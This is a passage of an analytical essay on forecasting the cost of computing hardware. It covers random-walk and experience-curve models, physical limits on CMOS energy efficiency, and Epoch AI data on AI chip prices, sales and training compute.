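| 10 | 5 | 0 | 150-fold | Factor of 16 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 22,000-fold | Factor of 14 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.63 | 22,000-fold | Factor of 35 |

These ranges are wide, but even the pessimistic end of each implies a large fall in cost, because transistors improved unusually steadily for a technology that improved so fast. Across the 53 technologies, those that improved faster had larger shocks, and K was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the rate of improvement. By that rule, transistors should have had a K of about 0.40. DNA sequencing, which improved faster than any other technology in the sample, had a drift of −0.84 and a K of 0.83.

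Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) report in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* that, since the method was published, renewable energy costs have typically stayed within its 95 percent ranges. Farmer helped develop the method, so this is not an independent check.

### When a challenger overtakes

The same model gives the chance that one technology will be cheaper than another at a given date. The expected gap between their log costs closes at a rate equal to the difference between their drifts. If their shocks are independent, the variance of the gap is the sum of the variances of the two forecasts.

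Suppose a challenger to silicon costs ten times as much per operation. It improves at 0.60 a year in log terms, while silicon improves at 0.40, close to the long-run rate for AI hardware. The initial gap is the natural logarithm of 10, or 2.30, and it closes by 0.20 a year, so the median crossing comes after 11.5 years.

After eight years, the expected gap is still 0.70. If K is 0.24 for each technology and both drifts are known exactly, the standard deviation of the gap is 0.24 × √16, or 0.96. The challenger is ahead only if the gap is more than 0.73 standard deviations below its expected value, which has a probability of about 23 percent. By the same calculation, the challenger has a 30 percent chance of still being behind in year 15.

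Real forecasts would be less certain. If the forecaster has to estimate each drift from 20 yearly changes, the chance of a lead in year eight rises to 27 percent. If the drifts are known but each technology has the K that its speed would suggest, the chance is about a third. Extra uncertainty makes both an early crossing and a very late one more likely.

The larger problem is knowing whether the challenger is improving faster than silicon. With five yearly changes for each technology and a K of 0.24, the difference between the two estimated drifts has a standard error of 0.15. The assumed difference is only 0.20, so a forecaster could not rule out that silicon was improving just as fast. If the device is not yet on sale, the forecaster has no prices from which to estimate its drift.

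The shocks may not be independent either. If research money goes back to the incumbent when a challenger runs late, as it did in lithography, the challenger's setbacks help the incumbent, which makes the gap between them harder to predict.

### Time or cumulative production

A trend over time assumes that costs would keep falling at the same rate however many units the industry made. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright proposed a different relationship, now called Wright's law:

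cost = constant × (cumulative production)^(−b)

Under Wright's law, each doubling of cumulative production cuts the unit cost by the same percentage. Early studies suggested cuts of about 20 percent, which corresponds to an exponent b of 0.32. If the law describes cause and effect, a government or company can make a technology cheaper by buying more of it.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared six formulas on 62 technologies, again by forecasting from past dates. Wright's law did best, and a generalised Moore's law, which extrapolates the trend over time, was close behind. A formula based on annual production did worse at short horizons. One that combined time with cumulative production fitted past data well but forecast so poorly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison. Forecast errors varied about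 ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

The two leading formulas perform alike because production usually grows exponentially. Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979 that if costs fall exponentially at a rate g and cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate r, costs also follow Wright's law with b equal to g/r. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) gives the figures needed to check this for computer hardware.

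| Technology | Yearly fall in cost (log) | Yearly growth in cumulative production (log) | Predicted b | Measured b | Noise, using time | Noise, using production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| DRAM | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Hard disks | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Laser diodes | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.23 |

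The last two columns show how much of the yearly change in cost each formula leaves unexplained. Using production data improves the fit slightly for transistors and worsens it for hard disks and laser diodes.

Lafond and colleagues also ran hindcasts on 51 technologies, with five-year windows as before. Wright's law forecast only slightly better than time alone, even with the considerable advantage of being given the true future production. Cumulative production adds little information beyond time because it grows so smoothly. When production grows by about 10 percent a year, random variation in the growth of the cumulative total is less than a quarter as large as in production itself.

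A forecaster using Wright's law also has to predict production, and those predictions have wide errors too. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) give a 90 percent probability that solar power will supply between 18 and 290 petawatt-hours a year by 2050, a 16-fold range. With the exponent b of 0.38 that Lafond and colleagues estimated for solar panels, that would mean roughly a threefold range in cost, before adding any error in Wright's law itself.

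The formulas give different forecasts when production stops growing exponentially, but the 2013 database had too few such cases to test them. A hardware transition could easily create such a case. If growth in the cumulative production of transistors halved, the yearly fall in cost would also halve under Wright's law, from 0.50 to 0.25, while the time trend's forecast would not change. Baumgärtner and Farmer still call the best method an open question. They cite research on the Second World War. It indicates that stimulating demand lowers costs, but also that Wright's law and a time trend had about the same predictive power.

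Under Wright's law, a successor to silicon could get cheaper quickly, because a technology with little past production can double its cumulative production quickly. To become ten times cheaper, it would need about four doublings if its b matched the transistor's 0.85, but about ten if its b were 0.32. Nobody knows a new device's b in advance. Wright's law also can't account for improvements made before a technology is produced in volume. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that some technologies improve this way, citing work by Funk and Magee.

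It is also unclear how much experience a new technology inherits from the old one. Atouife and Jenkins (2026) found in *The structure of technological learning* that cost forecasts for electrolysers, which use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen, differ widely depending on whether experience with one variant is assumed to lower the cost of the others. A new switch would presumably inherit much of silicon's experience if manufacturers could make it in existing chip factories, and much less if it needed new materials and machines.

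Farmer is an author of most of these studies, and they draw largely on one database, so they do not independently confirm each other. *Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) describes the random-walk models as a decade of work at one Oxford institute.

### Applying the error ranges to a hardware transition

Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that trends sometimes break. They did not model the breaks, but any in their data made the observed errors larger. They argue that breaks are neither large nor common enough to make forecasting useless. This argument is reasonable for established technologies like those in their sample, but much weaker for a transition to a new substrate.

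One reason is that they dropped 13 technologies from the sample after looking at the whole record, which a forecaster at the time could not have done. Several of these are commodities such as corn and crude oil, whose omission hardly matters here. But they also dropped nuclear electricity, whose cost rose during the period covered, and a forecaster in the 1950s might well have expected it to get cheaper. The sample also leaves out technologies that never reached the market. Nordhaus makes this objection to the 2013 study in Scientific American's *Moore's Law Found to Apply to Evolution of Technologies Beyond Transistors*: "History is written only about the victors."

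The series also follow particular devices. The DRAM series contains only silicon memory chips, so it can't show what happens to the cost of memory when something else replaces them. Nordhaus's own long series on the cost of computation spans changes in the underlying hardware, but it is a single history. DNA sequencing comes closest to a transition within the sample, because laboratories switched to a fundamentally different kind of machine around 2008. Costs then fell much faster, which nothing in the earlier data would have indicated, and this appears in the model only as a very large K.

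For transistors, the model gives a chance of about 1 in 65,000 that costs are no lower after four years, assuming a known drift of −0.50 and a K of 0.24. Estimating the drift from 20 yearly changes and setting θ at 0.63 raises this to about 1 in 240. Yet IBM's mainframes took three or four years to regain their single-processor speed after the move to CMOS, and the growth of clock speeds ended within about a year. These examples concern speed at one company or for one kind of chip, not cost across an industry, but they suggest that 1 in 240 is too low for a period that includes a change of substrate.

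A forecaster can add an assumed chance of a break to the forecast. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the transistor's rate of improvement drops from 0.50 to 0.10 after five years. If the drop happens, the median fall in cost over ten years is only 20-fold, which is below the simple 90 percent range. Including this possibility raises the overall chance of ending below that range from 5 percent to about 17 percent. The result depends heavily on the assumed 20 percent, which has to come from evidence about the technology because the price record can't supply it.

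A trend can also flatten without a sudden break. Baumgärtner and Farmer found that the cost of wind turbines has fallen by about 4 percent a year, while the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation, have not fallen. They therefore expect the cost of wind power to level off at about $35 per megawatt-hour. The cost of solar power should keep falling, because the cost of panels and its other costs have both fallen by about 12 percent a year.

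Computing could follow either pattern. Suppose four-fifths of its cost falls 1.5-fold a year and the rest stays fixed. The total falls 1.36-fold in the first year. Extending that rate for ten years predicts a 22-fold fall, but the actual fall would be 4.7-fold and could never exceed fivefold. Some chipmaking costs are even rising. *The real cost of sequencing* describes *Rock's law*, under which the cost of building a chip factory doubles about every four years, although a newer factory may also produce more computing power. A forecaster can anticipate such a floor by separating the costs, but not from the yearly noise in the total.

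## What physics allows silicon chips

Physics sets a minimum on the energy an operation uses, and we know roughly what that minimum is. A chip turns nearly all the electricity it draws into heat, so energy per operation also determines how much cooling it needs at a given speed. Chip designers already struggle with the energy that transistors and wires use, and with removing the heat. The size of atoms will constrain them later, and the minimum energy for erasing a bit will constrain them much later still.

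### Limits from nearest to most distant

The energy to switch a transistor follows the same relationship as in Dennard scaling:

switching energy = capacitance × voltage²

*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that switching one logic gate, a group of a few transistors, takes between 0.1 and 100 femtojoules in current processors (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules). The arithmetic for one 16-bit operation takes about 150 femtojoules. Nvidia's H100 uses about 700 femtojoules per operation at full speed, so most of its energy is used for things other than arithmetic.

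Thermal noise limits how far designers can lower the switching energy. The chance that noise flips a switch is roughly e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy barrier between the switch's two states, k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. If a tenth of the H100's 80 billion transistors switch in each clock cycle, the chip performs about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ switching operations a second. Limiting errors to one a year would require a barrier of about 61 kT, or 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules at room temperature. Today's most energy-efficient gates use 400 times as much.

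Wires have capacitance too, and it grows with their length:

wire energy = capacitance per unit length × length × voltage²

On-chip wires have a capacitance of about 2 picofarads per centimetre, so at 0.7 volts a signal uses about 100 femtojoules per millimetre. Sending a bit across a whole chip takes about 600 femtojoules, by Ho and colleagues' figures, and reading one from external memory takes about 5,000. Fetching a 16-bit number from memory therefore takes as much energy as about 500 operations, so an efficient chip has to reuse each number many times. Smaller transistors need less energy, but a thinner wire of the same length doesn't, because the neighbouring wires also move closer. Shalf notes that moving two numbers 2 millimetres across a chip already takes more energy than the arithmetic on them.

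All of this energy has to leave the chip as heat:

heat removed per second = (chip temperature − coolant temperature) / thermal resistance

An H100 gives off up to 700 watts from 8.1 square centimetres of silicon, or about 86 watts per square centimetre. Nvidia's 2026 chip, Rubin, is rated at 2,300 watts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance*, and its cooling water enters at 45°C. To keep the silicon below 100°C, the thermal resistance between the chip and the water must be at most 0.024°C per watt, about a third of the limit for an H100 cooled with the same water.

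Heat limits how fast one chip can run, not how much energy an operation takes, and buyers can spread work over more chips. The limit has also risen, and MUFG's *AI Data Center Infrastructure* (2026) charts a tenfold increase in power per chip since Nvidia's 225-watt K10 of 2012. But cooling also uses power. Ostrovsky (2026) writes in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that less than half of an AI data centre's power goes to the chips, and that much of the rest goes to cooling them.

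Transistor size is further from its physical limit. A simple measure is the average spacing:

spacing = √(chip area / number of transistors)

This gives about 100 nanometres for the H100, roughly twice the gate pitch of the most advanced processes. Published estimates of the smallest possible gate range from about 3 nanometres down to 0.5, the distance at which silicon's crystal pattern repeats. Ho and colleagues assume that a transistor is about five times as wide as its gate, which gives a minimum width of 2.5 to 15 nanometres. That would fit 10 to 370 times as many transistors into the same area as today's pitch of 48 nanometres allows. Smaller transistors would save energy mainly by shortening the wires between them.

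The most distant limit comes from the physicist Rolf Landauer, who argued in 1961 that erasing a bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

erasure energy ≥ kT ln 2

At 300 kelvin, Landauer's bound is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit erased. (Ho and colleagues give 4 × 10⁻²¹ because they leave out the ln 2, but this hardly affects their results.) A gate that uses 10⁻¹⁶ joules uses about 35,000 times that much energy. If a 4-bit operation erased only 30 bits, Landauer's principle would allow about 10¹⁹ operations per joule, several hundred thousand times what Rubin achieves.

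### The estimate of a 200-fold improvement

Ho and colleagues tried to find the practical limit for CMOS, which lies somewhere between today's chips and Landauer's bound. They add the energy of the switches to the energy of the wires:

energy per operation = switches × energy per switch + wires × capacitance per length × length × voltage²

They give each quantity a range of values that it might have in the most efficient chip possible.

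| Quantity | Today | Range at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 10⁻¹⁶ J or more | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ J |
| Switches, and wires charged, per 4-bit operation | About 300 | 30 to 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance | 2 pF/cm | 0.2 to 2 pF/cm |
| Wire length per switch | About 240 nm | 12.5 to 190 nm |
| Supply voltage | About 0.7 V | 0.1 to 0.6 V |

The number of switches has the widest effect because it multiplies both terms. A published design for a 4-bit multiplier needs about 370 transistors. Ho and colleagues round this down to 300 and assume that a tenth of them switch in each operation, which gives the low figure of 30. For the high figure, they allow ten times as many transistors, to include control circuits, and assume that all of them switch. The "today" figure of 300 comes from their analysis of the H100, which has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation per clock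 cycle. They assume that a third of those transistors serve 16-bit arithmetic and that a tenth of that third switch, then scale the result to 4 bits.

They then randomly sampled values from these ranges many times, weighting each order of magnitude equally and allowing for unknown correlations between the wire quantities. The results had a geometric mean of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule and a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five. If the distribution is roughly lognormal, the 90 percent range is about 3 × 10¹⁴ to 7 × 10¹⁶.

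To compare this with the H100, Ho and colleagues converted it to 16-bit operations. The circuit for a simple multiplier grows with the square of the number of bits, so they divided by 16 and got 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule. The H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹² per joule, which leaves room for about a 207-fold improvement. They estimate a 50 percent chance that gains will stop by that point, with a 90 percent range of roughly 15-fold to 2,900-fold.

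The central estimate doesn't require a circuit with fewer switches than the H100's, since 300 switches is also the middle of the range. Nearly all the improvement comes from the devices and wires. At the midpoints, the supply voltage drops to about 0.24 volts, which cuts wire energy eightfold, and the wires are a fifth as long, with a third of the capacitance per unit length.

The voltage looks the most doubtful of these. Ho and colleagues cite simulations in which a multiplier used the least energy at about 0.2 volts, but they also cite researchers who think a practical chip needs at least 0.5 volts. Using 0.5 volts in their central estimate, and counting only the effect on wires, raises the total energy about 2.6-fold and cuts the 207-fold improvement to about 80-fold. They also leave out leakage, which they find negligible at high enough voltages. At their lower bound of 0.1 volts, however,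 even an ideal transistor at room temperature passes only about 46 times as much current when on as when off, so leakage could matter considerably. The low end of their range for switching energy is also optimistic, because it equals about 7 kT, at which noise would flip a switch about once in 1,400 tries.

A limit on energy efficiency eventually limits how far costs can fall. When Ho and colleagues wrote their paper, an H100 sold for about $30,000, and running it for five years used about $3,000 of electricity. If the chip had been free but used the same amount of energy, the combined cost would have fallen only 11-fold.

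### How many years of headroom remain

The table provides an update using chips released since the H100. It divides each chip's peak speed by its maximum power, excluding the speed-up that Nvidia advertises for skipping zeros. Speeds for the B200 and B300, which belong to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, come from Nvidia's comparison of its own chips, with 16-bit speed taken as half of 8-bit speed. Rubin's speeds come from Nvidia's specifications.

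| | Maximum power | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | 700 W | 1.4 | 2.9 | – |
| B200 (2024) | 1,200 W | 2.1 | 4.2 | 8.3 |
| B300 (2025) | 1,400 W | 1.8 | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| Rubin (2026) | 2,300 W | 1.7 | 7.6 | 15.2 |
| Ho and colleagues' central limit | – | 290 | 1,180 | 4,700 |
| Limit divided by Rubin | – | 170 | 150 | 310 |

*Efficiency in trillions of operations per joule.*

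The remaining improvement is thus between 150-fold and 310-fold, depending on the number format, because real chips don't follow the square rule. Rubin is 8.75 times as fast at 4 bits as at 16 bits, while the rule predicts 16 times.

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives the most convenient rate, measured on 16-bit arithmetic. At that rate, Rubin's successors would reach the central estimate of the limit in 15 to 17 years, or the early 2040s. Starting from the B300 in 2025 gives 15 to 18 years. Using either end of the limit's 90 percent range moves the date about eight years earlier or later. Uncertainty about Rubin's power rating matters much less. The 2,300-watt figure comes from an unofficial source, but using the 1,800 watts that Nvidia first announced would shorten the wait by only about nine months.

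The rate of improvement is less certain than it looks. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that 16-bit operations per watt rose 55 percent a year in Nvidia's top chips between 2007 and 2025, which would leave only 11 to 13 years before the limit. But the paper used 32-bit speeds for chips made before 2016, which had no 16-bit hardware, so its trend includes one halving of precision. Removing that factor of two lowers the rate to about 50 percent a year. Since the H100, 8-bit efficiency has risen only 28 percent a year, and at that slower pace chips would take about 21 years to reach the same limit.

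### Lower precision and better devices

A buyer who always used the fastest format would have seen more improvement than this. From the H100 at 8 bits to Rubin at 4 bits, operations per joule rose 5.3-fold in four years. Halving the number of bits accounts for a factor of two, which leaves a 2.7-fold gain at constant precision. At 16 bits the gain was only 1.2-fold.

Even the 2.7-fold gain probably came in large part from design choices. Nvidia has been devoting a growing share of its chips to low-precision circuits, leaving less for other formats. The B300 is 50 percent faster than the B200 at 4 bits, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* reports that Nvidia reduced 8-bit integer and 64-bit performance to achieve this.

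Gains from lower precision will run out soon. A number needs at least one bit, so only two halvings remain below 4 bits, and Epoch AI doubts that even those are usable. If each halving doubled speed, as it usually does, the two together would make chips four times faster, which equals about four years of progress at 40 percent a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticise "Huang's law", a popular claim about the pace of GPU progress, for comparing 16-bit speeds on old chips with 4-bit speeds on new ones. They calculate that this comparison nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress.

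Nvidia is also turning to sparsity, which means skipping values close to zero. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that Nvidia's engineers presented this at the conference as the next step after 4-bit numbers. Rubin's hardware skips two values in every four, so it can at most double the speed, and Nvidia's advertised speeds show a gain of a factor of about 1.4. Like lower precision, sparsity reduces the work for each operation without improving the transistors.

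Whole systems can improve faster than their chips. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, measured 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt from a Rubin rack as from a Blackwell one when both ran the language model DeepSeek R1, although the Rubin chip's 4-bit efficiency is only 1.8 times the Blackwell chip's. The rest of the gain presumably came from memory, networking and software that kept the chips busier. Such gains help users just as much, but they run out once the chips are busy all the time.

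Chipmakers expect a much smaller improvement from the devices themselves. Ho and colleagues cite the industry's 2022 roadmap, which projects that by 2037 gate pitch will fall from 48 to 38 nanometres, supply voltage will be 0.6 volts and wire capacitance will not fall. If wire length shrinks with the pitch, the energy to charge a typical wire falls only 1.7-fold in 15 years. This estimate leaves out stacking, which could shorten wires further. Physics may permit a 200-fold improvement, but the industry has no plan to deliver it, so I would treat 15 years of headroom as closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

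### Which limits could move

Many earlier predictions of silicon's limits were wrong because engineers changed something that forecasters had treated as fixed. This happened repeatedly in lithography, and it has happened with energy too. In the early 2000s, the industry's roadmap predicted that leakage would soon account for most of a processor's power. If each transistor leaked 10 billionths of an amp, a typical figure for older designs, an H100 would waste 520 watts on leakage alone. The finFET cut leakage so much that, by Ho and colleagues' figures, the same number of transistors would waste about a hundredth of a watt.

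The wire terms could change in the same way, because they depend on several parts that engineers can replace. Ho and colleagues exclude optical links, computing inside memory and engineered nanomaterials such as carbon nanotubes, any of which might make moving data more efficient. They also exclude analog circuits. Better insulation between wires offers less. Silicon dioxide has a dielectric constant of about 4 and a vacuum has 1, so a perfect insulator would gain a factor of about four. Better cooling can raise the heat limit. Transistors can't become smaller than atoms, but chipmakers can stack them, although stacking makes the heat harder to remove.

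The limit set by thermal noise is much harder to get around. The error rate depends exponentially on the energy barrier, so accepting a million times as many errors would lower the necessary barrier by less than a quarter. Landauer's bound holds for any device that erases information, whatever its material. Cooling the chip doesn't get around it, because the refrigerator uses at least as much energy as the colder chip saves. Only reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, could escape the bound, and Ho and colleagues leave it out. But the bound is so far below today's energy use that it won't constrain ordinary chips for decades.

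Of the firm limits, voltage matters soonest. A transistor needs at least 60 millivolts for each tenfold change in current because heat spreads out the energies of its electrons. Changing the insulator, shape or size does not alter this minimum, though a switch that works on a different principle might. If no such switch arrives and the supply voltage stays at 0.5 volts or more, the central limit is reached about three years sooner at a rate of 40 percent a year.

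## What sales and price data show about today's AI chips

Silicon chips can still improve before they reach physical limits, but how quickly that makes computing cheaper depends on which chips companies make, what they charge and who buys them. Epoch AI's estimates of sales and prices cover all three from 2023 onwards.

### Performance per dollar

To find how much computing power buyers got for their money in each quarter, Epoch AI combines all the AI chips sold:

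performance per dollar = sum of (TPP × units sold) / sum of (price × units sold)

The data cover 24 chip models from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and the Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon. In constant 2025 dollars, average performance per dollar rose from 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second in early 2023 to 1.4 × 10¹² at the end of 2025. An exponential trend fitted to the twelve quarters grows 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent.

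Performance per dollar grew only about 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, to Blackwell. The averages below are calculated from Epoch AI's quarterly data, on a scale where an H100 at its 2025 price equals 1.

| Quarter | Average performance per dollar | Blackwell's share of spending |
|---|---|---|
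| Q1 2023 | 0.92 | 0% |
| Q2 2024 | 0.98 | 0% |
| Q4 2024 | 1.29 | 20% |
| Q2 2025 | 1.96 | 60% |
| Q3 2025 | 2.27 | 72% |
| Q4 2025 | 2.32 | 79% |

Individual chips changed much less than the average. The H100's score rose from 0.80 to 1.00 in almost three years, because its estimated price fell from $30,000 to $26,000 while other prices rose. The two main Blackwell products, the GB200 and GB300 (the B200 and B300 sold with an Nvidia CPU), scored 1.76 and 2.33 at the end of 2025. Once Blackwell made up four-fifths of spending, the switch to it could add little more to the average, which rose by only 2.5 percent in the last quarter. This looks more like the jumps and pauses of the Step And Wait model than steady growth.

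Part of the jump also comes from 4-bit arithmetic. The GB300 is no faster than the GB200 at 8 bits and costs about 16 percent more, so a buyer who needs 8-bit arithmetic gets less performance per dollar. It scores higher because it is 50 percent faster at 4 bits, and TPP uses whichever format gives the highest figure. Scoring the GB300 at 8 bits would lower the trend for the whole period from 49 percent to about 40 percent a year.

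Google's TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2 score 5.9 and 4.4, far above anything from Nvidia, mostly because of how the chips are priced. Google and Amazon design these chips for their own data centres, so Epoch AI prices them at what the companies pay their manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's prices include its profit. In its sales methodology, Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to make, and the usual price estimate is about $37,000. At its production cost, the B200 would score roughly 10. The two custom chips made up only about 5 percent of spending in the last quarter of 2025, so they don't distort the average much yet. If buyers moved to custom chips in large numbers, the average would rise even if no chip had improved.

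### What a forecaster would have concluded

The table shows the trend that a forecaster would have found at different dates, using today's estimates for the earlier quarters.

| Date of forecast | Quarters used | Yearly growth | Gain over the next five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | First six | 6% | 1.3-fold |
| End of 2024 | First eight | 19% | 2.4-fold |
| End of 2025 | All twelve | 49% | 7.3-fold |
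| End of 2025 | Last six | 97% | 30-fold |

Extending the mid-2024 trend would have put the average at 1.06 by the end of 2025, less than half the actual figure. Extending the trend through the last six quarters would probably overestimate future growth, because it assumes that the growth from a single change of chip generation will continue permanently.

Nvidia's product announcements would have been a better guide than any of these trends. In March 2024, Jensen Huang said the B200 would cost between $30,000 and $40,000. The chip was about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, which then cost about $28,000. At $35,000, the middle of Huang's range, the B200 would offer twice the H100's performance per dollar. When the GB200 went on sale, its performance per dollar was about 1.9 times that of the H100.

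A forecaster can apply the same method to Rubin, the next generation. Its peak speed at 4 bits is about 2.3 times the B300's, and it reached buyers at least 15 months later. At 49 percent a year, performance per dollar should rise about 1.65-fold in 15 months. To keep up with that trend, Rubin can cost at most about 1.4 times as much as a B300, or roughly $60,000. This method works only a year or two ahead because it depends on chips that have already been announced.

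The interval of 36 to 66 percent is a poor guide to the uncertainty in a longer forecast. Epoch AI calculated it by resampling the twelve quarters, so it reflects only the variation within a period that had one main change of chip generation. The next change could be much larger or smaller. A comparison over a longer period gives the rate some support, though it covers only two chips. The GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and has roughly 200 times the performance. That is 37 times the performance per dollar in nine years, which is also 49 percent a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) used a lower historical rate of about 30 percent a year.

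Many AI developers rent their chips. The same article reports that the hourly rental price of a GPU rose about 30 percent in the first months of 2026 because demand exceeded supply. The series on performance per dollar does not show this increase because it uses purchase prices and stops at the end of 2025.

### Computing power sold

The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's dashboard of November 2026. At that rate, it doubles about every nine months. In 2023, when ChatGPT's success set off a rush for H100s, it grew about sixfold.

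Estimates of this rate have fallen. In January 2026, Epoch AI fitted a single trend to sales since 2022 and got 3.3-fold growth a year, with a 90 percent interval of 2.7 to 4.1. The newer estimate of 2.5 lies outside that interval because the older trend averaged the 2023 surge with the slower growth that followed. Over three years, quarterly sales would grow 216-fold at the 2023 rate, 36-fold at the January 2026 estimate and 16-fold at the latest one.

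Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI found that the evidence for this was not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown could also reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not yet recorded any Rubin sales in the quarter that ended in July 2026. A single quarter can quickly change the apparent trend. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists an estimate that Broadcom, which manages production of Google's TPUs, shipped about 65 percent more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. Because the newer TPUs were more powerful, the computing power shipped doubled.

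The 2.5-fold rate agrees well with spending data. The largest cloud companies have increased their capital spending by about 70 percent a year, and multiplying that 1.7-fold growth by the 1.49-fold yearly improvement in hardware gives about 2.5. On a log scale, better hardware therefore accounts for about 44 percent of the growth in the world's supply, and higher spending accounts for the rest.

Nvidia's shipment figures provide a check on these sales estimates. Huang said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million, about 8 percent too high for Hopper and 15 percent too low for Blackwell. Errors of that size hardly affect a growth rate of 2.5-fold a year.

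The delay between selling a chip and running it matters more for the level of capacity. By the end of 2025, companies had sold chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s. About 16 million of those were running by then if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two.

Peak speed is also an imperfect measure of useful work. Capacity for running AI agents has grown faster than peak speed, according to an Epoch AI index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. The gain would have been smaller for tasks that depend mainly on arithmetic.

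### Spending and hardware in training compute

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, faster than the world's supply of chips. Epoch AI gives a 90 percent interval of four- to sixfold. This estimate has changed little, unlike those for chip sales. In 2022 Epoch AI estimated that training compute for notable models had grown about fourfold a year since 2010, and in 2024 it recommended a figure of four- to fivefold.

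The most recent part of the trend is the least certain, because Epoch AI has limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025. The largest training run in Epoch AI's summary, for xAI's July 2025 model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Fivefold growth would put the record at about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year later, but outsiders can't check whether anyone reached it, which is a problem for laws that apply above a compute threshold.

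Epoch AI's dashboard also shows training costs rising 3.5-fold a year. Multiplied by the growth in performance per dollar, that gives 3.5 × 1.49, or 5.2, which is very close to the growth in training compute. On a log scale, the split is:

hardware's share = ln 1.49 / (ln 1.49 + ln 3.5) = 0.40 / 1.65 = 24 percent

Better hardware accounted for about a quarter of the growth in training compute, and higher spending for about three-quarters. Spending here includes longer training runs as well as more chips, since using a chip for twice as long costs about twice as much. The hardware share could be anywhere from 17 to 37 percent, based on the ends of the intervals for training compute and performance per dollar.

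The close match is partly luck, because the fivefold rate starts in 2020 and the 1.49-fold rate in 2023. A longer period gives a different split. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90 percent interval of 2.0 to 2.9. They counted staff, energy, networking and chips, and spread the chips' purchase price over time. Epoch AI puts the growth in training compute since 2010 at 4.4-fold a year. If that rate also applies from 2016, the compute obtained per dollar rose about 1.8-fold a year, which accounts for about 41 percent of the growth in compute. Some of this gain came from using numbers with fewer bits, and some may have come from keeping chips busier.

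Companies' total compute spending has grown at a similar rate. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the growth at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and related infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These totals also include the cost of serving customers and running experiments, so they are only a rough check on the cost of training.

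Even if hardware had stopped improving, growth in spending alone would have increased training compute 3.5-fold a year. Hardware improvements still matter because spending can't keep growing at this rate for long. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of that year.

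The leading developers could expand their computing power faster than the industry because they started with a small share of its chips. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), but OpenAI and Anthropic together still used only about 15 to 20 percent of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, a 20 percent share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. After that, the two companies could grow only about as fast as total supply. Better hardware has accounted for nearly half the growth in that supply, so a stall in chip improvement would hurt frontier developers more in the 2030s than it would have in the past few years.

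### Packaging and memory

An AI chip combines a processor die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked memory placed beside the die. Advanced packaging mounts both on a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks how much of each of these three components the four main American designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) use.

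Packaging was the tightest constraint in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four designers used nearly all of TSMC's packaging capacity. TSMC then expanded, and their share fell to 80 or 85 percent. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) became the tightest constraint. Chinese companies had bought large amounts of HBM until US export controls cut them off, but American demand rose so quickly that the four designers used almost the entire supply in the second half of 2025. Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, one of the three companies that make HBM.

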